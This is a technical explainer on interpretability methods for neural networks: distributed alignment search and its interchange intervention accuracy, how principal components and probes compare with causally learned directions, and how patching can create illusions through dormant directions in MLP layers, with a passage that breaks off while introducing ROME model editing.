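Let the letters A to F stand for different objects, and consider this pair of inputs:

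- base: A, B, C, C. The left pair differs and the right pair matches, so the answer is false.
- source: D, D, E, F. The left pair matches and the right pair differs, so the answer is false.

Setting the base's left-pair variable to its source value makes both pairs match, so the algorithm predicts "true". The network can't reach this answer by ignoring the patch or copying the source's answer, since both would give "false". A subspace that holds only the identity of the first object would also give "false", because replacing A with D produces D, B, C, C, where the left pair still doesn't match.

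Geiger and colleagues trained small three-layer networks that solved the task perfectly, including on objects they hadn't seen. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 88% with one dimension for each variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. With eight dimensions each, the two variables fill the whole layer, so the 97% result is better evidence that they occupy small subspaces. The best groups of individual neurons found by direct search reached only 60%, while the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 73%.

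In the second layer, IIA for the two variables together was between 51% and 67%, and in the third it was about 50%, which is chance. By the third layer, the network may have combined the two comparisons into an answer, leaving no separate variables to swap. IIA for the alternative hypothesis, that the network keeps the identity of the first object as its variable, was near chance in every layer.

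Geiger and colleagues then froze the subspace for the left pair and searched inside it for the first object's identity. This also gave results no better than chance. The subspace seems to hold the relation between the objects but not their identities.

### The lexical entailment task

The same check had a very different result in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "People are not playing sitars" does not entail "people are not playing instruments", because they may be playing other instruments.

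The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. At layer 9, DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace for each variable, with an IIA of 100%. By the standard used for the equality task, BERT would seem to represent entailment between words as a variable.

A second search inside the entailment subspace found a smaller subspace for the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. Suppose the base words are "car" and "vehicle", so that the first entails the second. Replacing only "vehicle" with "taxi" should remove the entailment, and patching the smaller subspace has this kind of effect. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the larger subspace, which looked like a representation of entailment, is a data structure that stores the identities of both words, from which the relation can be worked out.

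The first search couldn't distinguish a network that stores the two words from one that stores the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, so both networks give the same outputs after the patch.

The accuracies in both experiments were measured on the pairs used to train the change of basis. This hardly matters for the equality experiment, where 640,000 pairs constrained a matrix with at most 1,024 entries. BERT's matrix has about 590,000 entries and was trained on at most 24,000 pairs, so accuracy on unseen pairs is a better guide there.

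### Boundless DAS

The original method requires a separate search for every subspace size one wants to try. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the directions. Each variable gets a block of coordinates in the new basis, with a lower boundary l and an upper boundary u. The patch gives coordinate i a share mᵢ of the source's value and 1 − mᵢ of the base's value, where

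mᵢ = σ((i − l)/β) · σ((u − i)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a temperature that falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. If the block runs from 0 to 300, coordinate 350 has a weight of about 27% at the start of training and almost zero at the end. The gradual edge lets gradient descent move the boundaries. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1.

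Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They prompted the model to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

Suppose the base question is whether $1.50 lies between $2.50 and $7.50, and the source question is whether $9.50 lies between $3.50 and $8.50. Both answers are no. But the source amount is above its lower limit, and the base amount is below its upper limit, so moving the first fact into the base should change the base's answer to yes.

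Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs and tested on 1,000 others, at seven layers and at each token from the start of the amount to the end of the prompt. The table shows each algorithm's highest IIA across these layers and tokens, along with the approximate result for a random change of basis.

| Variable in the algorithm | Random basis | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 50% | 90% |
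| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 50% | 86% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 60% | 70% |
| The pair of limits | 60% | 72% |

The two algorithms that check limits fit much better than the other two. Their IIA can exceed the model's 85% accuracy because a patch sometimes corrects a mistake. Taking the highest value over many places raises the IIA of all four algorithms, but the gap between the two pairs is too large for this to explain. In the successful searches, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions.

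The subspaces also worked on prompts outside the training set. Wu and colleagues learned one subspace for the range $5.49 to $8.49. Its IIA was 94% for that range and 95% for the range $2.51 to $5.51, which suggests that it encodes the result of the comparison rather than a particular price. The highest IIA was 83% when irrelevant sentences were added to the prompt. It was also 83% when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", although the subspaces then worked less well in the last few layers at the final token, where the model may already be preparing the answer word.

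### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both methods, and their subspace sizes vary widely. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) learns a single direction in the residual stream, while *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learns the boundaries to study how models keep track of pronouns. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) runs a separate search for each size and scores the results on held-out swaps. Some versions replace the orthogonal change of basis with a more general invertible map, which may be non-linear.

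In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a larger change by learning where to patch. A second network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and selects both the tokens and the subspace. They tested the method with Llama 3 8B on RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether a patch can change one attribute of an entity and leave its others alone. Its main score averages the success rates on these two aims. HyperDAS scored 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for a version of DAS that trains on both aims but patches a fixed token.

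HyperDAS also chooses the tokens and used about 2.4 times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of its directions. In late layers it often picked punctuation in structured text, an unexpected place for such attributes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a method this flexible might add information to a model instead of finding what is already there, and they restrict its choices to reduce that risk.

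### What a high accuracy means

A high IIA shows that the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output when one swaps this subspace between inputs like those tested. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) interprets IIA similarly, as agreement between the effects of two kinds of intervention. A stronger claim, such as that the network stores the variable itself, needs more evidence, as the lexical entailment case shows.

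The number also depends on the choice of pairs. When the base and source have the same value for the variable, the algorithm predicts no change, so even a patch that does nothing passes. In the equality task this happens half the time, so chance is 50%.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a middling score can result from a simple error. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute (p and q) or r, where each of the three was true half the time. At an early position, DAS found a subspace for the final answer with an IIA of about 78%. When they grouped inputs by whether swaps between them worked, the groups differed in whether "p and q" was true, which showed that the subspace tracked only r.

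If p, q and r are independent, a subspace that carries only r should score well, with an IIA of about 81%. Patching r alone gives the wrong output only when r is false in the source and "p and q" differs between the two inputs, which has a probability of 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%.

They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B on the RAVEL task of changing a city's language. IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Most swaps within these groups should leave the language unchanged, so they provide little evidence about whether intervening on the subspace can change it.

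Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. The formal result behind this covers every combination of inputs, while an experiment tests only a sample. Several algorithms at different levels of detail can also agree perfectly with the same network. For example, the two limit-checking algorithms for Alpaca don't conflict, because one of them leaves the upper limit to a later step.

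A low IIA is harder to interpret. The network may not use the variable, but the score could also be low because the search stopped at a poor solution, the network represents the variable non-linearly, or the researcher has not thought of the right algorithm.

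## Are the directions with the most variance the ones the network reads?

Several benchmarks patch principal components and DAS directions in the same way and compare how much the output changes. Some also test directions fitted to labelled examples, such as the weights of a probe. These directions depend on the variable being studied but, like principal components, not on what later layers do.

### Patching one direction at a time

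Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 English grammar tasks. Each task has pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature and call for different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They patched one direction of the residual stream in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

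If the base sentence calls for "is" and the source for "are", the score for a patch is

log [p(is)/p(are)] before the patch − log [p(is)/p(are)] after it

A patch that has no effect scores 0, and each point multiplies the odds of the source's word by about 2.7. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the score at the most effective position in the sentence, then averaged these scores over layers. They fitted the directions on 400 examples per task and tested them on 100 others.

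| Direction | Basis for choosing it | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Effect of patching | 3.94 | 10.24 | 10.74 | 9.95 |
| Linear probe | Predicting the feature | 1.16 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Difference in means | Average activation for one value minus the average for the other | 1.04 | 3.22 | 3.17 | 2.91 |
| First principal component | Variance | 0.48 | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.81 |
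| Linear discriminant | Difference in means, multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Random | None | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first principal component does much better than a random direction. In Pythia-1B, patching it typically multiplies the odds of the source's word by about 8. But the difference in means, which only requires sorting the examples into two groups and subtracting their means, multiplies them by about 24.

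DAS's lead is harder to interpret. Replacing the whole activation in Pythia-1B with the source's scored 4.23, and replacing only the DAS direction moved the output much further. DAS also did well on control tasks with arbitrary labels, so part of its lead comes from its flexibility. The whole-activation score is a more useful basis for comparison. The probe reaches 87% of it, the difference in means 75% and the first principal component 49%.

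### When the first component works

The average for the first component combines near-total failures with near-perfect results. These are scores for five of the tasks in Pythia-1B:

| Sentence pair and next words | First component | Difference in means | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard/guards behind the managers → is/are | 0.36 | 3.86 | 4.91 |
| What the young man did/ate was → make/for | 0.25 | 1.62 | 6.04 |
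| No/The consultant that the taxi driver has helped has → ever/never | 6.62 | 6.84 | 6.93 |
| While the/The lawyers lost the plans → they/full stop | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.17 |
| The infant who was brought/brought the sandwich from the kitchen → by/full stop | 4.67 | 4.67 | 5.63 |

A likely reason is how much else varies between the examples. The number task uses many different nouns, so the first component may separate guards from farmers instead of singular from plural. In the last three tasks, the same words mark the difference every time.

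The first principal component can change with the examples even when the network stays the same. Suppose half of the examples have each value of a feature, and the two average activations are a distance d apart. The feature then adds d²/4 to the variance along the line between the averages, which is 4 when d = 4. If the choice of nouns adds a variance of 1 in every direction, that line has a variance of 5 and is the first principal component. If the nouns instead add 9 along some perpendicular direction, that direction comes first, and patching it leaves the number unchanged.

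PCA is therefore most likely to find a variable when the inputs differ in little besides that variable. The benchmark doesn't show whether the missing features lie in the second or third component. In their smallest models, Arora and colleagues averaged up to five leading components into one direction, which lowered the scores. However, this isn't the same as patching the whole subspace those components span.

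### Changing one attribute of a city

An activation for a city's name carries many facts, which makes it a harder test. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to change one attribute without changing the others. If a patch from Tokyo to Paris carries only the continent, Llama 2 7B should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The benchmark also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and its score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and at preserving the others.

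| Method | Score on unseen entities | Score on unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained on both aims | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The adversarial probe searches for a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to decode. It clearly outperforms PCA, which does no better than replacing everything.

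Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from all the components, then patched the components to which it gave enough weight, rather than simply those with the most variance. The poor result could therefore mean that the components mix attributes together, or that a classifier is a bad way to choose between them.

### Choosing components by their causal effect

*MIB* removes the second possibility. It chooses components by training a mask, which has one adjustable number per component, so that patching the selected components gives the output that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. It also applies the same kind of mask to the original entries of the activation.

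Two of its tasks are multiple-choice questions, one about school science and one about the colours of objects. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, and the source question labels its options P to S and has its right answer second. Moving the source's position into the base should produce "B", while moving its letter should produce "Q".

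The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Task and variable | DAS | Principal components | Original entries | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, letter | 88% (99%) | 84% (100%) | 85% (100%) | 68% (100%) |
| Science questions, position | 74% (84%) | 72% (83%) | 69% (82%) | 47% (72%) |
| Colour questions, letter | 94% (100%) | 65% (99%) | 86% (100%) | 77% (100%) |
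| Colour questions, position | 77% (91%) | 53% (74%) | 66% (73%) | 46% (68%) |
| Continent of a city | 75% (83%) | 62% (74%) | 68% (80%) | 53% (62%) |
| Country of a city | 58% (64%) | 48% (54%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (53%) |
| Carried digit in addition | 54% (65%) | 37% (56%) | 47% (58%) | 35% (45%) |

PCA comes close to DAS on the science questions and on the position signal in the indirect object task, where the score is the squared error in predicting GPT-2 Small's logit difference. For the position signal, the error is 2.20 with DAS, 2.24 with PCA and 2.45 with whole attention heads. The gap is wider for the name signal, where the error is 2.08 with DAS and 2.33 with PCA.

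PCA does badly on the colour questions, probably because there were only about 100 examples. A set of N activations has at most N − 1 components with any variance, so PCA could find only about 100 in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Lack of data can't explain the results for cities, where PCA did worse than the original entries even with about 30,000 training examples. Every method scores low on addition, and *MIB* raises the possibility that the models have no variable for the carried digit.

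A good PCA score on this benchmark means that the variable fits well into a subspace spanned by some of the components. These need not be the top ones, because the mask can select components of any rank. If a variable lies along a direction halfway between two components, the mask has to take both, along with anything else they carry, while DAS can learn that direction itself.

Of the three benchmarks, only the grammar one tests the ranking by variance, and only for the first component. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later round of MIB, in which one team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised the average for a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that methods this expressive can find features that aren't in the model.

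### Why variance and use come apart

Massive activations can account for most of the variance while carrying little information about the text, and a direction with small variance can still have a large effect if the network reads it with a large weight. Training can also give different amounts of variance to features that matter equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of their inputs and tried to give each feature the same computational role. Features that were simpler or learned earlier tended to take up more of the variance, even when the network had learned all of them equally well.

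Suppose a network must output two features, each equal to 1 or −1. It stores the simple one as 3 or −3 and the complex one as 0.3 or −0.3, and its readout weights are 1/3 and 10/3. Both outputs are correct, and each depends only on its own feature. But the simple feature has a variance of 9 and the complex one 0.09, so a plot of the first principal component would show 99% of the variance and nothing about the complex feature.

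Neuroscientists have found a similar mismatch in the visual cortex. In *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons simultaneously in macaque V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and V2, which receives much of its input from V1. A few dimensions of V1's trial-to-trial activity were enough to predict the related fluctuations in V2, and they weren't the dimensions along which V1 fluctuated most. This result is correlational because the researchers didn't alter V1's activity along those dimensions, so a shared input to both areas could account for some of the relationship.

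### Probes that decode without steering

Probes can go wrong in the opposite way, by favouring directions with too little variance. Arora and colleagues noticed that penalising large probe weights made the resulting directions more effective when patched, but left open why. In Pythia-70M, the best penalty raised the probe's score from 1.72 to 2.70.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, investigated this for probes that predict a continuous quantity. They compared ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared prediction error, with ridge regression, which also penalises the squared weights with strength λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. They fitted ridge probes for about a dozen values of λ and kept the probe whose direction worked best in interventions. DAS provided a reference direction.

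The first test used a four-layer transformer that represents each token with 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues had trained it in 2024 to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between states an observer can't see. This process has three states and three symbols. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state, and each state emits its own symbol 85% of the time.

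The best possible predictor tracks a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After a single A, the belief is 85% for the first state and 7.5% for each of the others, so there is a 67% chance that the next symbol is also A. Researchers can calculate both the belief and the right prediction exactly, so they know what the network should output if an intervention changes its belief.

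Emneby and colleagues used all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols. They steered the network by making the smallest change to the activation that moved the probe's output to a new belief, then compared the network's prediction with the correct one for that belief.

The second test used Llama 2 7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", about people born between 1900 and 1999. The probe predicted the birth year from the layer 8 residual stream at the last token of the name. The intervention was the usual patch along one direction. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, a successful patch should move the model's expected decade from about 2 to about 8.

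| Test | Direction | Error in decoding | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief state | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Belief state | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Belief state | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth year | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth year | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
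| Birth year | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

All errors are mean squared errors. Each method gives a plane for the belief state, because three probabilities that add up to one have two degrees of freedom. The angle is the larger of the two principal angles between the planes.

The least-squares probe decodes best in both tests but is almost useless for steering. In Llama, steering with it gives an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe decodes less accurately but steers nearly as well as DAS. As the penalty λ increases, the decoding error keeps rising, while the intervention error falls and then rises. A researcher who chose λ by decoding accuracy alone would therefore make it too small.

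### Why least squares inflates quiet directions

The reason is easiest to see in the coordinates of the principal components, where activations are uncorrelated and the weight on each component can be worked out separately. For n examples, let zⱼ be the j-th activation's coordinate along one component, and fⱼ the quantity to predict, both with their means subtracted. The ridge probe chooses the weight w that minimises

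Σ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

With λ = 0, the probe divides by the variance alone, so even a tiny covariance produces a large weight if the component hardly varies.

Even if a component z is unrelated to f, their covariance in a sample of n points is typically about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are their standard deviations. The least-squares weight on z is then about σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks.

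Suppose a regression uses 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1. One component has a standard deviation of 2 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the target, so its covariance with the target is 1 and its least-squares weight is 1/4. Another component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no true relation to the target. Its chance covariance with the target is about 0.00011, and dividing by its variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1, more than four times the weight on the informative component. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 adds 1.25 to the variance each covariance is divided by. This reduces the informative component's weight only to 0.19 but reduces the other's to about 0.00009.

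In Llama, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096 components. Chance alone would put about 11 components outside that range, so most of the 120 that fell outside it probably carry real information about birth year. The least-squares probe can inflate the noise in the thousands of other components.

The formula also links two results from the grammar benchmark. With a very large λ, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a two-valued variable gives the difference in means. With λ = 0, least squares gives the same direction as the linear discriminant, provided the covariance matrix can be inverted. In Pythia-1B, the difference in means scored 3.17 and the linear discriminant scored 0.29, although both use the same labels. A plausible reason why the linear discriminant barely beat a random direction is that it divides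 by small, poorly estimated variances.

### How far the result goes

Emneby and colleagues fitted and evaluated their main probes on the same data, which makes the least-squares probe look better at decoding birth years than it is. When they held out a fifth of the prompts, the least-squares probe's error was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's errors were 0.27 and 0.28. An ordinary check on unseen data would have revealed the problem in Llama.

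That check would not have worked for the belief state. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe had a decoding error of 0.0004, against 0.0049 for the ridge probe, but it still couldn't be used to steer the network. Sampling noise can't explain the result in the main experiment either, because the data include every sequence, so some low-variance directions must have a small but consistent covariance with the belief. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. A variance that small looks like rounding error, and it may be a by-product of normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries and so leaves one direction constant. The near-right angle between the probe and DAS in this test may therefore depend heavily on this detail of the architecture. Llama's probe spreads its weight over many components, so it is the more informative case.

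Closeness to DAS is only partly independent evidence for the ridge probe, since λ was selected using the same kind of intervention error that DAS was trained on. But the selection was between only about a dozen directions, each fitted purely to decode, and one of them came within 26° of DAS in a 4,096-dimensional space, where two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The comparison of 7.1 with 6.4 is less secure, because DAS had many more parameters to fit to the data it was scored on. Both methods also leave large errors. The square root of 6.4 is about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 decades for no intervention.

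The effective directions had far more variance than the least-squares ones, about 180 times as much for the ridge probe in Llama, but they were far from the highest-variance directions. Llama's first principal component had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, and the ridge probe put little weight on it. Looking for birth year in the first component would have missed it, and so would relying on the most accurate probe.

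Part of the link between variance and effect comes from the test itself, because a patch between natural inputs makes only small changes along a low-variance direction. In Llama, a typical patch along the least-squares direction was about 13 times smaller than one along the ridge direction. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the subspace of the 100 components with the most least-squares weight and found no direction that changed the predicted decade. This is good evidence that natural variation in that subspace has little effect on the answer, but the network might still respond to a change much larger than any that occurs naturally.

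## How can a patch change behaviour through a direction that is normally inactive?

A patch along one direction combines part of the source activation with the rest of the base activation, and the network may never produce that combination on its own. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output as a hypothesis predicts, even when it is applied to a part of the network that contributes almost nothing to the task. They call this an interpretability illusion, though other researchers dispute the name.

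### The argument

A patch along a direction v has the intended effect only if the source and base activations differ along v and later layers respond to that difference in the right way. A direction that carries a variable the network uses has both properties. But v can also get them from two unrelated directions:

- A causally disconnected direction, n, differs between the inputs but never affects the output.
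- A dormant direction, r, would change the output if it took an unusual value, but it has nearly the same value on all the inputs in question.

Patching along n does nothing because no later layer responds to it. Patching along r does nothing because the source and base have the same value there. Now let n and r be perpendicular unit vectors, and patch along their sum, scaled to length one: v = (n + r)/√2. If the source exceeds the base by δ along n, it exceeds it by δ/√2 along v, so the patch adds

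(δ/√2)v = (δ/2)n + (δ/2)r

The first term has no effect. The second moves the activation by δ/2 along the dormant direction, where the source and base don't differ. The disconnected part supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant part turns that difference into a change in the output.

The two parts can have different weights. If v = n cos α + r sin α, the patch moves the activation along r by δ cos α sin α, which is largest at α = 45°. A search that rewards larger effects should therefore tend towards equal weights.

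### A network with three hidden values

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. Given a number x, it computes the hidden vector h = (x, 0, x) and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected because it does not affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The third passes x to the output.

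Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as follows:

1. The projection onto v is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source.
2. The difference is 4/√2. Multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding this to the base vector gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's value.

After the patch, the third coordinate still has its base value of 1. The second coordinate contributes the other 4 units of output. It is 0 on every ordinary input, and the patch changed it only because the first coordinate differed between the two inputs. The table compares this patch with others that use the same source and base.

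| What is patched | Hidden vector after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

A search scored only on outputs, such as DAS, can't distinguish (1, 1, 0)/√2 from h₃, since patching either one gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs. But patching h₁ and h₂ together has no effect, even though the plane they span contains (1, 1, 0)/√2, because h₂ then gets its source value, which is 0. The plane contains two perpendicular directions that change the output by +4 and −4 when patched separately, and these changes cancel when both are patched.

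### Why MLP layers are prone to this

Suppose one component writes a signal to the residual stream, a later one reads it, and an MLP layer between them plays no part in the task. The signal bypasses the MLP layer through the residual stream, much as x reaches the output through h₃. Makelov and colleagues argue that the layer's hidden vector will still usually contain both directions needed for such a patch.

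The dormant direction exists because the layer's output matrix can write in any direction in the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix has full rank and more inputs than outputs, so every such direction has a hidden vector that the matrix maps to it. The layer could therefore write the signal that the later component reads, even if it never does so on the task.

The layer receives the stream, including the signal, as input, and three quarters of its hidden space lies in the nullspace of its output matrix. The disconnected direction should therefore exist if the signal survives the layer's non-linear function. Makelov and colleagues tested this condition on ordinary text by adding a small random vector to the stream or subtracting it, then training a classifier to tell from the hidden vector which they had done. The classifier was 87% accurate when the random vector was 1% as long as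 the stream's activation and 99.6% accurate when it was 10% as long.

They also looked at the nullspace part of the hidden vector alone. For pairs of differences between activations, they compared the inner products before the non-linear function with the inner products in the nullspace after it. In every layer except the first, one set predicted about 80% or more of the variance in the other, so the nullspace keeps much of the arrangement of the activations. They prove that if it kept the arrangement exactly, a flat boundary that separates two classes before the function would have a counterpart after it.

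If the argument is right, many unused MLP layers should contain a misleading direction. Makelov and colleagues tested this in two settings. They found that such directions occur in trained models, but two settings are too few to show how common they are.

### The indirect object experiment

The first setting was the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. The MLP in layer 8 comes between the S-Inhibition heads, which write the signal about the order of the names, and the Name Mover heads, which read it. The original study of the circuit found no significant contribution from this MLP.

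Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction in this layer's hidden vector at the last token. They then patched it between sentences that had the same two names in opposite orders, aiming to make the model choose the wrong name.

Their main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), the fraction of the difference between the model's logits for the right and wrong names that a patch removes. On these sentences, the right name's logit is higher by about 3.3 on average. A patch that lowers this difference to 1.65 scores 50%, one that makes the wrong name's logit higher scores over 100%, and one that increases the difference scores below zero. They also reported interchange accuracy, here the share of patches that give the wrong name the higher logit.

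| What is patched in MLP layer 8 | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole hidden vector | −8% | 0.0% |

Patching one direction removes nearly half of the model's preference, but replacing the whole hidden vector, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the preference. The toy network shows the same pattern, since the patch's effect disappears when every coordinate comes from the source.

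The second and third rows come from what one can call the rowspace test. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a part in the nullspace of the output matrix and a part in its rowspace, then patched along each part separately. If the network used the learned direction as it stands, removing the nullspace part should make little difference, because that part can't affect the output. Instead the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. (The toy network is too small for this test, since its readout has only one row and every rowspace part points the same way.)

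The remaining 13.5% shows that the rowspace part isn't perfectly dormant. The nullspace part of the learned direction has length 0.65 and the rowspace part 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the argument predicts. If the effect is proportional to the movement along the rowspace part, these figures imply that the two name orders differ about six times as much along the nullspace part as along the rowspace part. A plot of the test sentences along each part agrees at least qualitatively, since the nullspace part separates the two orders much better.

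Makelov and colleagues also measured what the layer writes to the stream along the direction to which the Name Mover heads' attention is most sensitive. Without the patch, this output depends only weakly on the order of the names, but the patch makes the dependence strong and reverses its sign.

With an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, the patch rarely changes which name gets the higher logit. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the order signal and several others read it, so one component could be important without being able to reverse the answer alone. This is a good reason to measure logits as well as answers. A researcher who looked only at answers would probably have dismissed this direction rather than been misled by it.

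The rowspace test doesn't reject everything that DAS finds. A direction learned in the residual stream after layer 8 kept most of its effect in a similar test.

### Checks on the result

The 46.7% comes entirely from sentences that DAS did not see in training, which is evidence against its having memorised details of the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with different names, objects and places in the two sets. When they trained directions in every layer, the effect was largest in layer 8 and high in the layers next to it. In the other layers it stayed small, even when they trained on only two names, which makes overfitting easier. This fits the argument, since the signal must already be in the stream when the MLP layer reads it, and a later component must still be able to respond.

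Alternatively, the layer may represent the order of the names in more than one dimension. With a 100-dimensional subspace, DAS reached an FLDD of 62% and an interchange accuracy of 13%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its nullspace and rowspace parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by all the parts. Although this larger subspace contains the original one, patching it gave an FLDD of only 17% and an interchange accuracy of only 2%. Patching the two kinds of direction together gives the dormant ones their ordinary source values, as with h₁ and h₂ in the toy network.

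The most telling check tested whether the layer's learned weights matter. The researchers built an MLP layer with random weights and biases, scaled so that its outputs were about as long as the real layer's. They used DAS to find a direction in the random layer's hidden vector. To keep the model working, they left the real layer in place and added to its output the change that the patch made in the random layer's output. Patching along this direction lowered the logit difference even more than patching along the one found in the real layer.

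Random weights contain nothing learned about names or their order, so they can only pass on what is already in the stream. Their output matrix can write in any direction. The success of the patch is therefore stronger evidence about the layer's position in the network than about what it computes.

### Factual recall

The second setting was a larger model, GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. It completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues chose 40 pairs of facts that the model completed correctly, covering 8 kinds of relation. For each pair, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer's hidden vector at the subject's last token. Patching along this direction from "Colosseum" into "Eiffel Tower" should make the model output "Rome".

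Patching the learned directions often changed the answer. Patching only their rowspace parts did not, and replacing the layer's whole hidden vector had a negligible effect. In the published version of the study, Makelov and colleagues report that the difference between the two subjects' hidden vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the nullspace part and about 0.4 with the rowspace part, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The inputs therefore differ mainly in the part that the output matrix ignores.

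This test was easier than the indirect object experiment, because each direction had to work for only one pair of facts, not for new sentences. It shows that such directions arise readily, but not that one direction could control many facts.

### Why edits can succeed in layers that do not store the fact

The same calculation applies to rank-one model editing (ROME; Meng et al., 2022), a method for permanently changing facts in a model. ROME replaces an MLP layer's output matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a has the same dimension as the residual stream and b has the same dimension as the hidden vector. For a hidden vector u, the edit adds (b·u)a to the layer's output. The researcher chooses b to respond to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and a to produce the new answer.

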